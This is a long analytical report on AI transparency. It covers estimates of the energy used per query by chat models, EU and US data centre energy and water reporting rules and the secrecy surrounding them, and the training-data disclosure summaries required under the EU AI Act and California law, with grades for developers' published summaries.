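For a single answer, an outsider needs to know how much of a server's time the answer took up:

Energy per answer = server power × (tokens in the answer ÷ tokens served per second) × PUE

Suppose a server draws 8 kilowatts, produces 10,000 tokens per second across all its users, and writes a 500-token answer. The answer takes a twentieth of a second of the server's time and uses 0.11 Wh. With a PUE of 1.2, the total is 0.13 Wh. If the same server produced only 1,000 tokens per second, the total would be 1.3 Wh.

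A tenfold difference in speed is quite possible. A server has to read the model's weights from memory to produce each token, but one reading can serve many users at once. A busy server therefore spreads its electricity over far more tokens than a nearly empty one. Larger models and longer conversations take up more memory, which leaves room for fewer users at a time.

Outsiders do not see a server's total speed. A user can time how quickly text appears on the screen, but that measures only one conversation. If the text appears at 50 tokens per second, the server could be handling 20 such conversations, for a total of 1,000 tokens per second, or 200, for a total of 10,000. The user would notice no difference, but the energy per answer would differ by a factor of ten.

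*Typical-query energy figures mislead institutional AI electricity demand* (Garland and Heneghan, 2026) uses a more detailed version of the formula, with separate times for processing the user's prompt and generating the answer, since a server processes text much faster than it generates it. It also multiplies the result by 1.31 to cover electricity not counted in the server's active time. This factor allows 8% for demand that rises and falls during the day, 10% for the network and 10% for spare machines. The network allowance draws on Nvidia's power specifications for a reference system. Garland and Heneghan call the other two illustrative assumptions, since they did not measure them at any particular provider.

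Garland and Heneghan checked part of their model against speeds Nvidia published from tests of open models on known hardware. They used six of these tests to tune their model and then predicted the speeds in 13 others. The predictions were typically off by a factor of about 1.6. The error is probably larger for a commercial service, because an outsider would also have to guess the model's size, the type of server and the number of users sharing it.

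### What the developers' own figures include

Google and OpenAI have each published similar-looking figures for the energy used by one query. Google reported a median of 0.24 Wh for text prompts in its Gemini apps, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the average ChatGPT query uses 0.34 Wh. The French developer Mistral published a life-cycle study that gives emissions instead of energy use.

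| Developer | Figure | What it includes | What it omits or leaves unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google, August 2025 | 0.24 Wh for the median text prompt | AI chips, the rest of the server, idle machines, cooling and other overhead | Training, outside networks, users' devices; the mean for all prompts |
| OpenAI (Altman), June 2025 | 0.34 Wh for the "average" query | Not stated | The method, the model and the meaning of "average" |
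| Mistral, July 2025 | 1.14 grams of CO2 equivalent for a 400-token answer | Running the model and making the hardware | Users' devices; energy in Wh |

Google explained its method in a technical paper, which makes its figure by far the most useful of the three. The AI chips account for 58% of the 0.24 Wh, and the processors and memory around them for 25%. Idle machines kept ready for busy periods or failures add 10%, and cooling and other overhead add 8%. Google also calculated that it would have reported 0.10 Wh if it had counted only the active chips. A developer could therefore honestly publish either figure for the same prompt, depending on what it counted.

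Altman gave his figure in a blog post without explaining how it was calculated. It could cover the chips alone or the whole data centre, and "average" could mean the median or the mean. Microsoft Research's figure of 0.31 Wh for a median prompt, which Garland and Heneghan also cite, is weaker support for Altman's figure than a measurement would be, because it comes from a model with assumptions about power and spare capacity.

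Mistral's study covers more of the environmental impact, but outsiders can't convert its result, 1.14 grams of CO2, into watt-hours. That figure would correspond to about 23 Wh on a grid that emits 50 grams of CO2 per kilowatt-hour, and under 3 Wh on one that emits 400 grams. Both are upper limits because the 1.14 grams includes emissions from making the hardware, and Mistral did not publish enough to separate those out.

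Users can't learn much about long reasoning from any of the three figures. Many current models write thousands of tokens of reasoning before they answer. If a model writes 10,000 tokens of reasoning and then a 500-token answer, it produces 21 times as many tokens as for the answer alone. In the example above, that would raise the energy from 0.13 Wh to 2.8 Wh, even on the fast server. Google's median would hardly change if a tenth of its prompts led to reasoning this long, because a median depends only on the prompt in the middle.

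An energy figure for one chat prompt also doesn't apply to a task done by an AI agent. An agent that fixes a bug may call the model dozens of times after one request from the user, and each call may include long files for the model to read.

Leaving out training can matter too. If a developer used 24,000 MWh to train a model that then gave 100 billion answers, training would add 0.24 Wh to each answer, the same as Google's median. If the model gave a trillion answers, training would add only 0.024 Wh to each. Outsiders can't tell which figure is closer for any major model, because developers don't publish detailed figures on use.

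Energy figures go out of date quickly. Google said the energy used by its median prompt fell 33-fold in the year to May 2025. Better software and hardware can quickly lower the energy used per token, while longer reasoning and more agents raise the total. The 2025 figures are therefore a poor guide to how much energy the same companies' services use in late 2026.

### How outsiders estimate closed models

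Anyone can download an open model, run it and measure the power. In *The Compression Paradox in LLM Inference*, Johnson (2026) uses software that reads the chip's power draw ten times a second and adds it up over the run. Johnson then adds 25% for the rest of the server and multiplies by a power usage effectiveness (PUE) of 1.2, for a total of 1.5 times the chip's own energy.

These measurements also vary widely. Luccioni and colleagues list chip-only results from 0.06 Wh per thousand queries, for a very small language model, to 3,426 Wh per thousand (about 3.4 Wh per query), for the much larger Command-R Plus. Even models of similar size can differ greatly. Johnson cites tests in which a model with 65 billion parameters used 3 to 4 joules per token on older chips, while one with 70 billion used 0.39 joules per token on H100s with 8-bit numbers. For a 500-token answer, that is about 0.5 Wh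 versus 0.05 Wh.

A laboratory can measure an open model's energy use accurately and still get a figure far from what a commercial service uses to run the same model. The service may use newer chips and share each server among many more users, which would reduce the energy used per request. It may also keep more machines idle, which would increase it.

Outsiders estimating the energy use of a closed model usually start by guessing its size. In February 2025, Epoch AI estimated that a typical query to OpenAI's GPT-4o used about 0.3 Wh. It assumed 100 billion active parameters, 500 tokens of output and chips running at 10% of their peak speed. At 2 FLOP per parameter per token, the answer takes 10^14 FLOP, or about one second on one H100. The estimate was close to the figure Altman gave four months later, which suggests that the order of magnitude is right. But doubling both the parameter count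 and the chip speed would have given the same energy, so the agreement doesn't confirm either assumption.

Johnson's formula for closed models also depends on size. It multiplies the square root of the parameter count by the number of tokens, counting each output token as four input tokens. For a 100-token question and a 500-token answer from a model with 100 billion parameters, it gives about 1 Wh. If the model had 400 billion parameters, the estimate would be about 2 Wh. Johnson tested the formula against measurements of one small open model and found an average error of about 40%. The error is likely to be larger for a closed model, because its size isn't public.

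Johnson used the formula to test whether shorter prompts save energy. With the most heavily shortened prompts, the average answer from DeepSeek's chat model grew from 21 tokens to 798, and the estimated energy rose by 2,140%. Johnson counted the tokens but calculated the energy rather than measuring it, so the exact percentage deserves little weight. The experiment is still good evidence that changing how people use a model can greatly alter the length of its answers, and probably the energy they take.

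Another approach estimates energy use from how fast a service responds. *How Hungry is AI?* (Nidhal Jegham and colleagues, 2025) combines response times with assumptions about the servers behind each service. It estimates that a short GPT-4o query uses about 0.4 Wh and a long prompt to the most energy-intensive reasoning models uses around 30 Wh. Because the response times are measured, this method is better than a pure guess about size. But it also has to assume how many users share a server, and the example with 20 and 200 conversations shows how much the estimate depends on that number.

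*From Global Benchmarks to Local Evaluations* (Dalerci, Michael and colleagues, 2026), by the German team behind *MÖVE*, is the broadest recent comparison. It estimates the energy used by 39 models on nine German-language datasets, with tasks such as summarising legal texts and answering questions. The team recorded how many tokens each model wrote and entered these counts, with the model's size, into a tool called EcoLogits. For closed models, they used the sizes assumed in EcoLogits.

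Average energy use ranged from 0.647 Wh to 40.6 Wh per query, a 63-fold difference, with a median of 1.788 Wh. Summaries took more energy than the other tasks because they were longer, and reasoning models used particularly large amounts. Several small models performed competitively while using much less. These results are quite useful to a public authority choosing among open models, since the sizes and output lengths are known.

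These results shouldn't be compared directly with the developers' figures. Even the lowest of the 39 is more than twice Google's median. The German tasks probably needed longer answers than a typical chat prompt, and the assumptions in EcoLogits may be too high for a large, busy service. It isn't possible to tell from the study how much each contributes to the difference. Dalerci and colleagues call their results comparative estimates rather than complete measurements, and urge particular caution with closed models.

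### Why a typical query is a poor guide to the total

Multiplying Google's median of 0.24 Wh per prompt by the number of prompts doesn't give the electricity an organisation's AI use takes, because a few energy-intensive queries can raise the total without changing the median. If nine queries take 0.3 Wh each and the tenth takes 10 Wh, the total is 12.7 Wh. Multiplying the median of 0.3 Wh by ten gives 3 Wh, which misses about three quarters of the energy. Facility totals, which the next section covers, don't help either, because they combine all of a data centre's customers and services.

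Garland and Heneghan studied how large this error could be for Australian universities. They modelled six kinds of request, from ordinary chat to deep problem solving, and gave each a range of lengths. They based the size and structure of the AI models on four recent open ones, including DeepSeek V4 Pro and Kimi K3. They then ran the calculation many times, varying everything they could not observe, such as how many staff and students use AI and how often an agent makes extra calls.

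In the paper's results, the most energy-intensive 10% of requests use about 60% of the electricity. Multiplying a typical figure by the number of prompts users type misses 70% of the total for present-day use (an error of about 3.4 times) and 93% in a 2030 scenario with many more agents (about 15 times). Elsewhere, the paper puts the error from using a median at two to six times, so the size of the error is less certain than its direction.

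For a university with 20,000 students, the model currently gives an average of 17.3 MWh a year, with a range of 3.1 to 47.1 MWh, a factor of 15. The typical-query method would give about 5 MWh. For the 2030 scenario, the model's average is 287 MWh, with a range of 42 to 831 MWh.

The weakest part of the study is its assumed mix of requests. Garland and Heneghan assume that ordinary chat makes up 20% to 40% of requests and deep problem solving 2% to 10%, because nobody outside the AI companies has good data on this. The 60% figure depends on that assumption, and if the universities' users mostly asked short questions, the typical-query method would do much better. A provider could settle the matter for any customer by reporting the total energy used by that customer's requests, or at least the mean for each kind of task.

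### How much AI use has any energy disclosure

Luccioni and colleagues examined what had been disclosed about the energy use of the 20 most used models in May 2025 on OpenRouter, a service through which software developers send requests to many different models. Only one, Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, had published energy or emissions figures. Three others, DeepSeek R1, DeepSeek V3 and Mistral Nemo, had enough other published information, such as chip type and training time, for outsiders to make an estimate. The other 16 had neither published figures nor enough information for an estimate.

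Measured by tokens, 84% of use on OpenRouter went to models with no environmental disclosure, 14% to models that allowed an estimate and 2% to the model with direct figures. OpenRouter's customers are not typical of everyone who uses AI, and the count leaves out people who use ChatGPT or Gemini directly. The count also predates Altman's and Google's statements. Treating those as disclosure would raise the share of use with some figure attached, although neither gives the energy for a particular model.

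Among 754 notable models released from 2010 to early 2025, the share with direct energy or emissions figures peaked at 10% in 2022. It then fell as more companies sold access to their models without publishing details. By the first quarter of 2025, most new notable models had no environmental disclosure at all.

The German study suggests that this had not changed much by spring 2026. Dalerci and colleagues checked public documents between March and May and found no training energy figure for 33 of their 39 models (84.6%). For 31 of them, the developer had not published a method for measuring it either. The similarity to Luccioni's 84% is a coincidence, because that figure is a share of tokens, not models.

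Developers that had signed the Code of Practice scored only slightly better overall than those that had not. They did better mostly on advice about how to use the model, and the two groups differed little on energy. These scores don't show that the signatories broke the Code, which lets them give the energy figure only to regulators. A German ministry that wants to choose the more efficient of two closed models therefore has to rely on estimates, even if both developers have signed the Code and reported their training energy to the AI Office.

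## Energy and water reported by data centres

Data centres' electricity and water meters offer another way to find out how much energy AI uses. A site's metered total doesn't depend on guesses about model size or energy per query. The EU has required operators to report these totals since 2024, and the United States has proposed a national survey. But very few of the figures are public, and the total for a shared building doesn't show how much any one AI developer used.

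### What EU operators must report

The EU revised its Energy Efficiency Directive in 2023 to cover data centres. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1364* (2024) sets out the details and applies to sites whose servers, storage and network equipment have a combined power demand of at least 500 kilowatts. About 50 of Nvidia's eight-chip H100 servers would reach that threshold, so any site that trains large models is far above it. Operators first had to report by September 2024, and since 2025 they have had to report every May on the previous calendar year.

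Whoever runs a data centre must report its energy and water use. In a "colocation" data centre, customers install their own servers and rent space, power and cooling, but the operator reports for the whole site. Operators give the site's name, owner and location. They don't have to name their customers or report AI separately from other computing.

The two main energy figures are the site's total consumption, measured where the supply enters, and the amount the computing equipment uses. Dividing the first by the second gives the site's power usage effectiveness (PUE). Operators also report water use, waste heat reused elsewhere, renewable energy, refrigerants, cooling temperatures, and server and storage capacity. They must keep a record of their meters and measurement points for ten years, which would help later audits of the figures.

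The water figure covers only what enters the site, and power stations can use far more to generate the site's electricity. Of Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta, only Meta discloses this indirect use, according to Axios' *AI boom puts Big Tech's transparency to the test*. Alex de Vries-Gao, a researcher at VU Amsterdam, calculated from Meta's 2025 disclosures that its indirect use was about 24 times the water used at its data centres. He doesn't know whether the ratio is typical. Peter Gleick, a water researcher, told Axios it was probably not fair to hold the companies accountable for this water, though he thought the question legitimate. But leaving out indirect use distorts comparisons, because an operator can cut its on-site water use by switching to cooling that uses more electricity.

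### How much of this reaches the public

The Commission publishes totals and averages for each country and for the EU as a whole. These include the number of reporting sites, their energy and water use, and their average PUE. It publishes a country's averages for a particular type or size of data centre only if there are at least three such sites in the group.

Even the totals are incomplete. Schmidt and Joyner reported in *How Big Tech wrote secrecy into EU law* (2026) that only 36% of eligible data centres, about 770, had filed reports, which implies that nearly 1,400 had not. The Commission considered only 80% of the submitted data accurate and reliable.

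Stanciuc (2026), in *Complaint accuses EU of hiding data centres’ energy and water use*, reported that the Commission's total for 2025 was 20.7 terawatt-hours of electricity and more than 8 million cubic metres of water. The electricity total is less than 1% of the EU's electricity. Yet the 2024 regulation cites a forecast of 3.2% by 2030, and the growth rate it gives implies that data centres already used well over 2% in 2018. The gap presumably comes from sites that didn't report and sites too small to have to. The Commission's figures also show energy use rising 26% and water use 52% in 2024, but some of that growth could come from more operators filing reports.

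### How the site figures became confidential

Article 5(5) of the regulation requires the Commission and national governments to keep all figures for individual data centres confidential. It also classifies them in advance as commercially sensitive under the EU's laws on access to documents and environmental information, so that officials can refuse requests for them.

In its first draft, from December 2023, the Commission said only that it would publish the data in aggregated form. Early in 2024, Microsoft and DigitalEurope, a lobby group whose members include Amazon, Google and Meta, each proposed the same new article making site data confidential. Schmidt and Joyner found that the final text, published that March, included the article almost word for word. Landmark Chambers' *The EU Data Centre Regulation*, a commentary by British barristers, notes that both organisations also asked for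 changes they didn't get, and that many others took part in the consultation. The barristers could find no detailed explanation of the article from the Commission.

The regulation gives a brief reason for its confidentiality clause. The directive protects trade secrets and calls for a database that is public only in aggregate, so the Commission concluded that it had to keep the underlying figures confidential. This is a weak argument for such a broad clause, because the directive exempts information that is a trade secret and the clause treats every figure as one. The directive also tells member states to make operators publish information about their own sites. The clause doesn't prevent this, but national enforcement has been patchy. The Journal reported that Ireland missed the first two reporting deadlines.

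A Commission official told Schmidt and Joyner that the final text reflected the feedback received, and the Commission said confidentiality had always been part of its proposal. Schmidt and Joyner's sources said officials also feared that operators would stop reporting if the figures became public. That could happen, but reporting is compulsory, and nearly two thirds of eligible sites had failed to report even when promised confidentiality. Better enforcement would probably improve the database more than confidentiality has.

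Microsoft gave the Commission two main reasons not to publish figures for individual sites, both quoted by Landmark Chambers. Competitors could use a site's electricity and data traffic to see where demand was strongest and where to invest. Attackers could use its bandwidth to work out how much traffic would overwhelm it, or its energy use to identify important targets. The bandwidth point is the most convincing, but it doesn't apply to water or annual electricity use. A March 2026 draft of new rules, the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation* (2026), drops the data traffic indicators anyway. Microsoft has also since published water and power figures for individual locations, which de Vries-Gao called a significant improvement.

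Trade groups made similar arguments in California against AB 222, a bill to make developers publish the energy used to train any model above 10^25 operations. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection doubted these arguments in its analysis, *AB 222* (2025), noting that Google had disclosed its training energy for 2022 and 2023 without any apparent loss of competitive advantage. California also already publishes the energy use of large buildings, including data centres, on an interactive map, and the committee knew of no major security problem as a result. Google's disclosure is less reassuring now that developers compete much more fiercely, but the map is good evidence that annual site totals can be published safely.

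### The Lighthouse Reports complaint

Lighthouse Reports' *Data Centre Silence* (2026) describes a year-long attempt to obtain the site figures. Reporters for the Dutch non-profit newsroom and its partners filed freedom of information requests in all 27 member states for the full set of indicators. They also asked the Commission for a sample of its database.

In an email in early 2025, a senior Commission official reminded national authorities of their duty to keep site data confidential. The official added that the Commission had so far refused every request for such data from the media and the public, according to the Irish Examiner's *US tech firms successfully lobbied EU to hide environmental toll*. Lighthouse says the Commission is still withholding each site's actual demand on the grid, water use and waste heat. Lighthouse also accuses officials of making the little they released difficult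 to read, Stanciuc reported.

Charis Papaevangelou made a narrower request, asking the Commission for site figures without the names. Leaving out the names would address much of the concern about competitors, although people could probably still recognise the largest site in a small country from its electricity use alone.

In September 2026 Lighthouse Reports took its case to the Aarhus Convention Compliance Committee. The Aarhus Convention, which the EU joined in 2005, is a treaty that gives the public a right to environmental information. *Why we made a legal filing to the Aarhus Convention Compliance Committee* (Lighthouse Reports, 2026) argues that the Commission is breaching the treaty both in how it wrote the law and in how it applies it.

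The legal argument looks strong. The Aarhus Convention lets authorities protect commercial secrets, but they must interpret that exception narrowly and weigh it against the public interest. Landmark Chambers cites a ruling by the EU's Court of Justice that, under the EU directive applying these rules, authorities must do this weighing for each request and can use a general rule only as a guide. The Aarhus committee found Slovakia in breach because its nuclear authority had declared whole categories of information secret with no possibility of release. Article 5(5) does much the same for data centres. Ten legal scholars told Schmidt and Joyner that the clause could violate EU transparency rules, and members of the European Parliament have called it unlawful, according to Investigate Europe's *MEPs demand Commission scrap ‘unlawful’ secrecy on data centre environmental footprint*.

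The committee was due to rule in November on whether the complaint is admissible, but no report of a decision had appeared by early December 2026. Even if Lighthouse wins, the committee can't strike down an EU regulation. The Commission could also replace the blanket clause with case-by-case decisions and still refuse some requests.

### Labels and outside estimates

The European Commission proposed a public label for each data centre on 21 September 2026, shortly before Lighthouse filed its complaint (European Commission, *EU takes steps to rate and set minimum standards for data centres*, 2026). The Parliament and the Council then had two months to scrutinise the rules (The Brussels Times, *EU eyes tighter control on data centre power as demand surges*, 2026). Linklaters' *Sustainability labelling for European data centres* (2026) summarises the July draft, under which the first labels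 are due by 15 August 2027. Each site gets one grade from A to G for its PUE and another for its water use per kilowatt-hour of computing. A PUE of 1.15 or less gets an A, and anything above 1.90 gets a G.

Lighthouse objects that these are ratios, and that the label leaves out total consumption. A site that uses 1,000 gigawatt-hours (GWh) a year with a PUE of 1.1 would get an A, while one that uses 10 GWh with a PUE of 1.5 would get a worse grade. People who live nearby or plan the local grid need to know the total. The grades would still help outsiders estimate training energy. If they knew where a developer had trained its model, they could replace a guess at the PUE with a fairly narrow range. The accuracy of the grades will depend on the operators' own reports, since the Commission won't review whether to require audits until 2028.

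Journalists have made their own estimates for individual sites. Schmidt and Joyner (2026), in *Revealed*, describe a database of about 2,900 active and planned data centres in 32 countries, which they and their partners compiled from commercial sources, operators' statements, planning documents and satellite images. They estimate that Europe's data centres now cause 17 million tonnes of greenhouse gas emissions a year, and that this could rise to about 130 million if companies build all roughly 800 planned sites at full capacity.

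They consider it unlikely that companies will complete every project, so the higher figure is closer to an upper limit than a forecast. Estimates based on a site's capacity also depend heavily on how much of that capacity the site uses. A 100-megawatt data centre uses 876 GWh a year at full load and 438 GWh at half load. The Commission could check the estimates for hundreds of these sites against figures it already has.

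### The proposed US survey

The United States has no equivalent of the EU database. On 27 November 2026 the Energy Information Administration (EIA), the government's energy statistics agency, proposed an annual survey of every data centre designed for at least 1 megawatt of computing equipment. Voltgrid News' *EIA Proposes Data Center Energy Survey* (2026) says the agency expects about 1,400 respondents, who would together spend 12,200 hours a year on the form, or just under nine hours each. Comments close on 26 January 2027, and the EIA plans to run the survey later that year.

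The notice says only that the EIA would collect data on energy consumption and on related physical and operational characteristics, without listing the questions. They may resemble those in three voluntary pilots that the EIA launched in March 2026. The pilots covered energy sources, electricity use, site characteristics, servers and cooling systems in Texas, Washington state, and the area around Washington, DC. Neither the notice nor the description of the pilots mentions water use or a separate figure for AI. The notice also doesn't say whether companies would have to respond. If responding is voluntary, the response rate may be low, as it was even under the EU's compulsory scheme.

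The US Energy Information Administration would publish only aggregated results, under a 2018 law on confidential statistics. That law generally allows agencies to use survey answers only for statistics, so a regulator couldn't use them to check an AI developer's energy report.

The survey would replace influential estimates with measured figures. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, a US government laboratory, estimated that data centres used 4.4% of the country's electricity in 2023 and projected a wide range of 6.7% to 12% by 2028. The survey would cover only past use, so it couldn't replace forecasts, but forecasters could use its data as a starting point.

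Maksimov points out in *Information Is Power* that most of the largest operators publish one electricity total for the whole organisation, so Amazon's could combine data centres with warehouses and grocery stores. Maksimov cites a 2024 study of 13 major operators of AI data centres, which found that only Google had published the electricity used by its AI hardware, and only Meta and Apple regularly separated data centres from the rest of the company. Maksimov wants Congress to make reporting mandatory and to require separate figures for training models and for running them. Without those figures, the US Energy Information Administration could measure how much electricity data centres use but would still have to estimate how much of it goes to AI.

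### California's emissions reports

California's reporting rule applies to companies rather than individual data centres. Billion-dollar companies that do business in the state had to file their first reports on greenhouse gas emissions in November 2026. The rule covers about 2,500 companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, neither of which had published a carbon report before, according to Marketplace's *How much is AI contributing to climate change?* (2026).

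These reports are a poor guide to the energy that AI uses. They cover a company's direct emissions and those from the energy it buys. When a developer rents servers, the cloud company or the data centre generally buys the electricity. A large share of the emissions from training and running the developer's models may therefore be in another company's report, combined with those of thousands of other customers. Reports on supply chains, due in 2027, would have covered more of these emissions, but a federal appeals court blocked those reports.

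Companies that own their data centres report more of the relevant emissions, but they too don't report AI's share separately. Estimating energy use from emissions also requires guessing how clean the electricity was, as it did for Mistral's figure.

| Scheme | Who reports | What the public gets |
|---|---|---|
| EU database | Operators of sites of 500 kW or more | Totals and averages for each country and the EU |
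| EU label, first due in August 2027 | The same operators | Grades for each site, without total energy or water use |
| Proposed US survey | Data centres of 1 MW or more | Aggregated statistics |
| California's emissions reports | Billion-dollar companies doing business in the state | Emissions for each company, without a figure for AI |

### Dividing a site's total among its tenants

Even if the EU published every site's total, outsiders would still have to work out each tenant's share. Suppose a data centre uses 400 GWh a year. One tenant, an AI developer, rents 40% of the capacity and runs it at 90% load on average, while the other tenants run theirs at 40%.

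The simplest method is to split the site's 400 GWh in proportion to rented capacity. The developer rents 40% of the capacity, so this gives it 160 GWh. But the developer uses on average 90% of the capacity it rents, while the other tenants use 40% of theirs. Its average load is therefore 36% of the site's capacity (0.4 × 0.9), and theirs is 24% (0.6 × 0.4). This means the developer accounts for 60% of the electricity that the computers use (36 / 60). Splitting the site's total in that proportion gives it 240 GWh, which is 50% more than under the first method.

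Outsiders may learn from press reports or company filings how much capacity a tenant rents, but they rarely know how much power it draws. AI developers have good reason to keep expensive chips busy, so dividing a building's energy use among tenants by rented capacity will probably underestimate the developers' share if the other tenants are less active.

Meter readings for each tenant's servers would give the electricity used by a developer's servers, but not the share of cooling and other overhead to assign to that developer. If a site uses 400 GWh and has a power usage effectiveness (PUE) of 1.25, the computers use 320 GWh and everything else uses 80 GWh. In this example, the developer's servers use 192 GWh and the developer has 40% of the site's capacity. Dividing the overhead in proportion to electricity use brings the developer's total to 240 GWh, while dividing it in proportion to capacity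 brings the total to 224 GWh. Either method is defensible, so a reporting rule would need to specify one.

The tenant may also be a cloud company that rents the same servers to several developers. Its electricity use would then have to be divided again, using records of which customer ran which job. Most large developers use many sites, some outside the EU, so an accurate figure for a developer's share of one building's electricity covers only part of its total use.

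Trade groups opposing AB 222 argued that it is difficult to isolate the energy used to train AI models because data centres serve many purposes. That is true for the operator of a shared building, but a developer can calculate the figure from its own chip-hours. A site's total is most useful for checking that figure when one company occupies the whole building, since its training there can't have used more electricity than the building did. In a shared building, the total is a much looser limit. A colocation operator could tighten that limit by reporting each tenant's meter readings, which it often has because it sells tenants their power, but the EU's rules don't require this.

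## Where training data came from

Only the developer has anything close to a full record of its training data. The EU and California both require developers to describe this data publicly, but developers can meet much of either law's requirements with very general answers. An author who wants to know whether a developer used a particular book usually has to test the model. A website owner can also check whether the developer's crawler visited the site.

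### What the EU template requires

Under Article 53(1)(d) of the AI Act, the developer of any general-purpose model on the EU market must publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of its training content, even if it releases the model openly. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) sets out the form of the summary, which covers every stage of training but not documents that the finished model looks up while answering. The detail required depends on where the data came from.

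| Source | What the developer must give | What it can leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Public datasets | Name of and link to each large one; general description of the others | Names of the smaller ones |
| Data licensed from rights-holders | Whether it has such licences, and for which media | Licensors, works and amounts |
| Other private datasets | Names of the main ones, if publicly known; otherwise a general description | Names not already public |
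| Its own web crawling | Crawlers' names, purpose and behaviour; dates; types of site; the top 10% of domain names by amount of content | Individual pages and works; the other 90% of domains |
| User data | Whether it used any, from which services and in which media | Amounts |
| Synthetic data | Names of the models that wrote it, if on the market; information about any others | Amounts |
| Anything else, such as books it scanned | A description in words | Amounts |

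Developers must also describe how they respect opt-outs from text mining and how they remove illegal content. They give the total amount of data only in broad bands. For text, the bands are under 1 billion tokens, 1 billion to 10 trillion, and more than 10 trillion. The upper limit of the middle band is 10,000 times its lower limit. Llama 3.1 405B and DeepSeek-V3, each trained on about 15 trillion tokens, would be in the same top band as a model trained on 100 trillion.

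A public dataset counts as large if it makes up more than 3% of all the public data the developer used in that medium. A developer that used 10 trillion tokens of public text wouldn't have to name a dataset of 300 billion tokens, enough for 2 million books of 150,000 tokens each. Books3, a collection of nearly 200,000 pirated books that several developers have used, is about a tenth of that size.

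The list of domain names is the most useful part of the form for a website owner, but it covers only sites crawled by the developer or on its behalf. Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages that many developers use, counts as a public dataset, so a newspaper whose articles reached the developer only through Common Crawl won't be on the list. Small companies need to list only the top 5% of domains or 1,000 domains, whichever is fewer. MLex's *EU’s core data-disclosure requirement for AI models sparks confusion* reported uncertainty about what the 10% rule covers soon after the template came out.

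The AI Office can check whether a developer has filled in the form correctly, and fine the developer if it hasn't, but it won't check whether the developer used a particular work. Open Future, a European think tank that had proposed a more detailed form, welcomed the form's structure but complained in *A Step Forward, But Not Far Enough* that the Commission had replaced precise quantities with approximate ranges.

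### What California requires

AB 2013 is now section 3111 of California's Civil Code. It lists twelve items and applies to generative AI systems released since the start of 2022, with exemptions for some security, aviation and defence systems.

| Item | An answer that could be enough |
|---|---|
| 1. Sources or owners of the datasets | Unclear; perhaps a list of a few sources |
| 2. How the data serves the system's purpose | A general description |
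| 3. Number of data points | A range |
| 4. Types of data points | The kinds of labels, or general characteristics |
| 5. Copyright, trademarks and patents | Whether the datasets include any protected data |
| 6. Purchase or licensing | Whether the developer bought or licensed datasets |
| 7. Personal information | Whether the datasets include any |
| 8. Aggregate consumer information | Whether the datasets include any |
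| 9. Cleaning and other processing | Whether the developer did any, and why |
| 10. Collection period | Dates, and whether collection continues |
| 11. First use in development | Dates |
| 12. Synthetic data | Whether the developer used any |

Half of the items are essentially yes-or-no questions, and some of the answers are obvious for a model trained on the web. Almost any large crawl contains copyrighted text, so a novelist learns nothing about her own books from a "yes" to item 5.

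The law requires a "high-level summary" but doesn't define the term or provide a compliance mechanism, according to Crowell & Moring's *California's AB 2013 Requires Generative AI Data Disclosure by January 1, 2026* (2025). An earlier version of the bill called for a "description of each dataset". The law firm ECJ reads the change as recognition that a developer's choice of datasets may itself be a trade secret. But ECJ also says that a single summary of all the datasets arguably defeats the law's purpose, and asks whether a list of sources that doesn't show who supplied which dataset would satisfy item 1.

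OpenAI's Californian disclosure lists public internet sources, licensed datasets, synthetic data, and data from users and human labellers (Orr, 2026, *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide*). Copyright holders can't learn from it whether their work is included. Even so, xAI is still fighting the law that requires these disclosures in court (see "Legal powers to obtain the records").

California requires developers to disclose a few things that the EU form doesn't, such as when they first used the data. But the EU form requires much more information that an outsider could act on, such as dataset names and domain names, which people can look up.

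### How researchers graded the first summaries

The fullest study of the EU summaries is *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* by Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026). They split the form into 242 items and scored each as sufficient (1), partly sufficient (0.5) or insufficient (0), giving important items more weight. They combined clarity, completeness, consistency and correctness into a transparency score, and accessibility and comprehension into a usefulness score. After averaging the scores across the parts of the form, they converted the two totals into grades from A to F. They treated optional fields as compulsory, to reward developers who gave more than the minimum, and left out fields that didn't apply.

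A search in January 2026, more than five months after the duty to publish training data summaries took effect, found none from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta, Mistral or xAI. OpenAI and Google had published only brief descriptions in their model cards, which Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* judged to fall far short of what the template requires. The search found four summaries from smaller developers and a similar document in the repository for Microsoft's Phi-4.

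Apertus scored highest, with 92.9% for transparency and 97.1% for usefulness (A and A+). Hugging Face's SmolLM3-3B, the Polish model Bielik v3 and the image generator Bria 3.2 scored 82% to 88% for transparency. Microsoft's Phi-4 scored 33.3% for transparency and 24.5% for usefulness (D and F). Its document lacked whole sections, and Microsoft had answered a question about public data by saying that it follows the laws on personal information.

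The failing grade for Phi-4 is a little harsh. The graded document isn't labelled as an AI Act summary, and Blankvoort and colleagues weren't sure Microsoft meant it as one. Microsoft also released Phi-4 in December 2024, and developers have until August 2027 to publish summaries for models that were on the market before August 2025.

The grades measure how well a developer filled in the form, not how much the public learns. Bria AI trained its model only on licensed data, for which the form requires very little, so it could score 100% on most sections without naming any licensor. The graders also couldn't compare any summary with the training data itself. One person scored each document and another checked the scores, so their lack of disagreement isn't strong evidence that independent graders would agree.

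*How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* (2026) shows that small teams can complete the form. Blankvoort and colleagues argue that well-funded companies should be able to do the same. They suspected that the large developers were taking advantage of the year before the Commission could enforce the rule.

### What the large developers have published since

The timing of the next summaries supports that suspicion. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 is dated 23 July, and OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.5* (2026) is dated 29 July, four days before enforcement began.

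By 7 August, Blankvoort and Pandit's research group in Dublin had found 39 training data summaries and thought 20 were missing, according to AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026). No developer had listed the websites it crawled. Most named Common Crawl but not which of its dated releases they had used. Common Crawl publishes an index of each release, so naming the release would have let website owners look up their own pages.

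AI Accountability Lab's later count, *GPAI Training Transparency*, lists 80 summaries. The group has graded 64 of them. Only six got an A or A+ for transparency, all from European developers. OpenAI's and Anthropic's all got a C or C+ for transparency and a D+ for usefulness. Google's did slightly better on usefulness. The group could find no summaries from the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Tencent and ByteDance in early August, but all three now have them.

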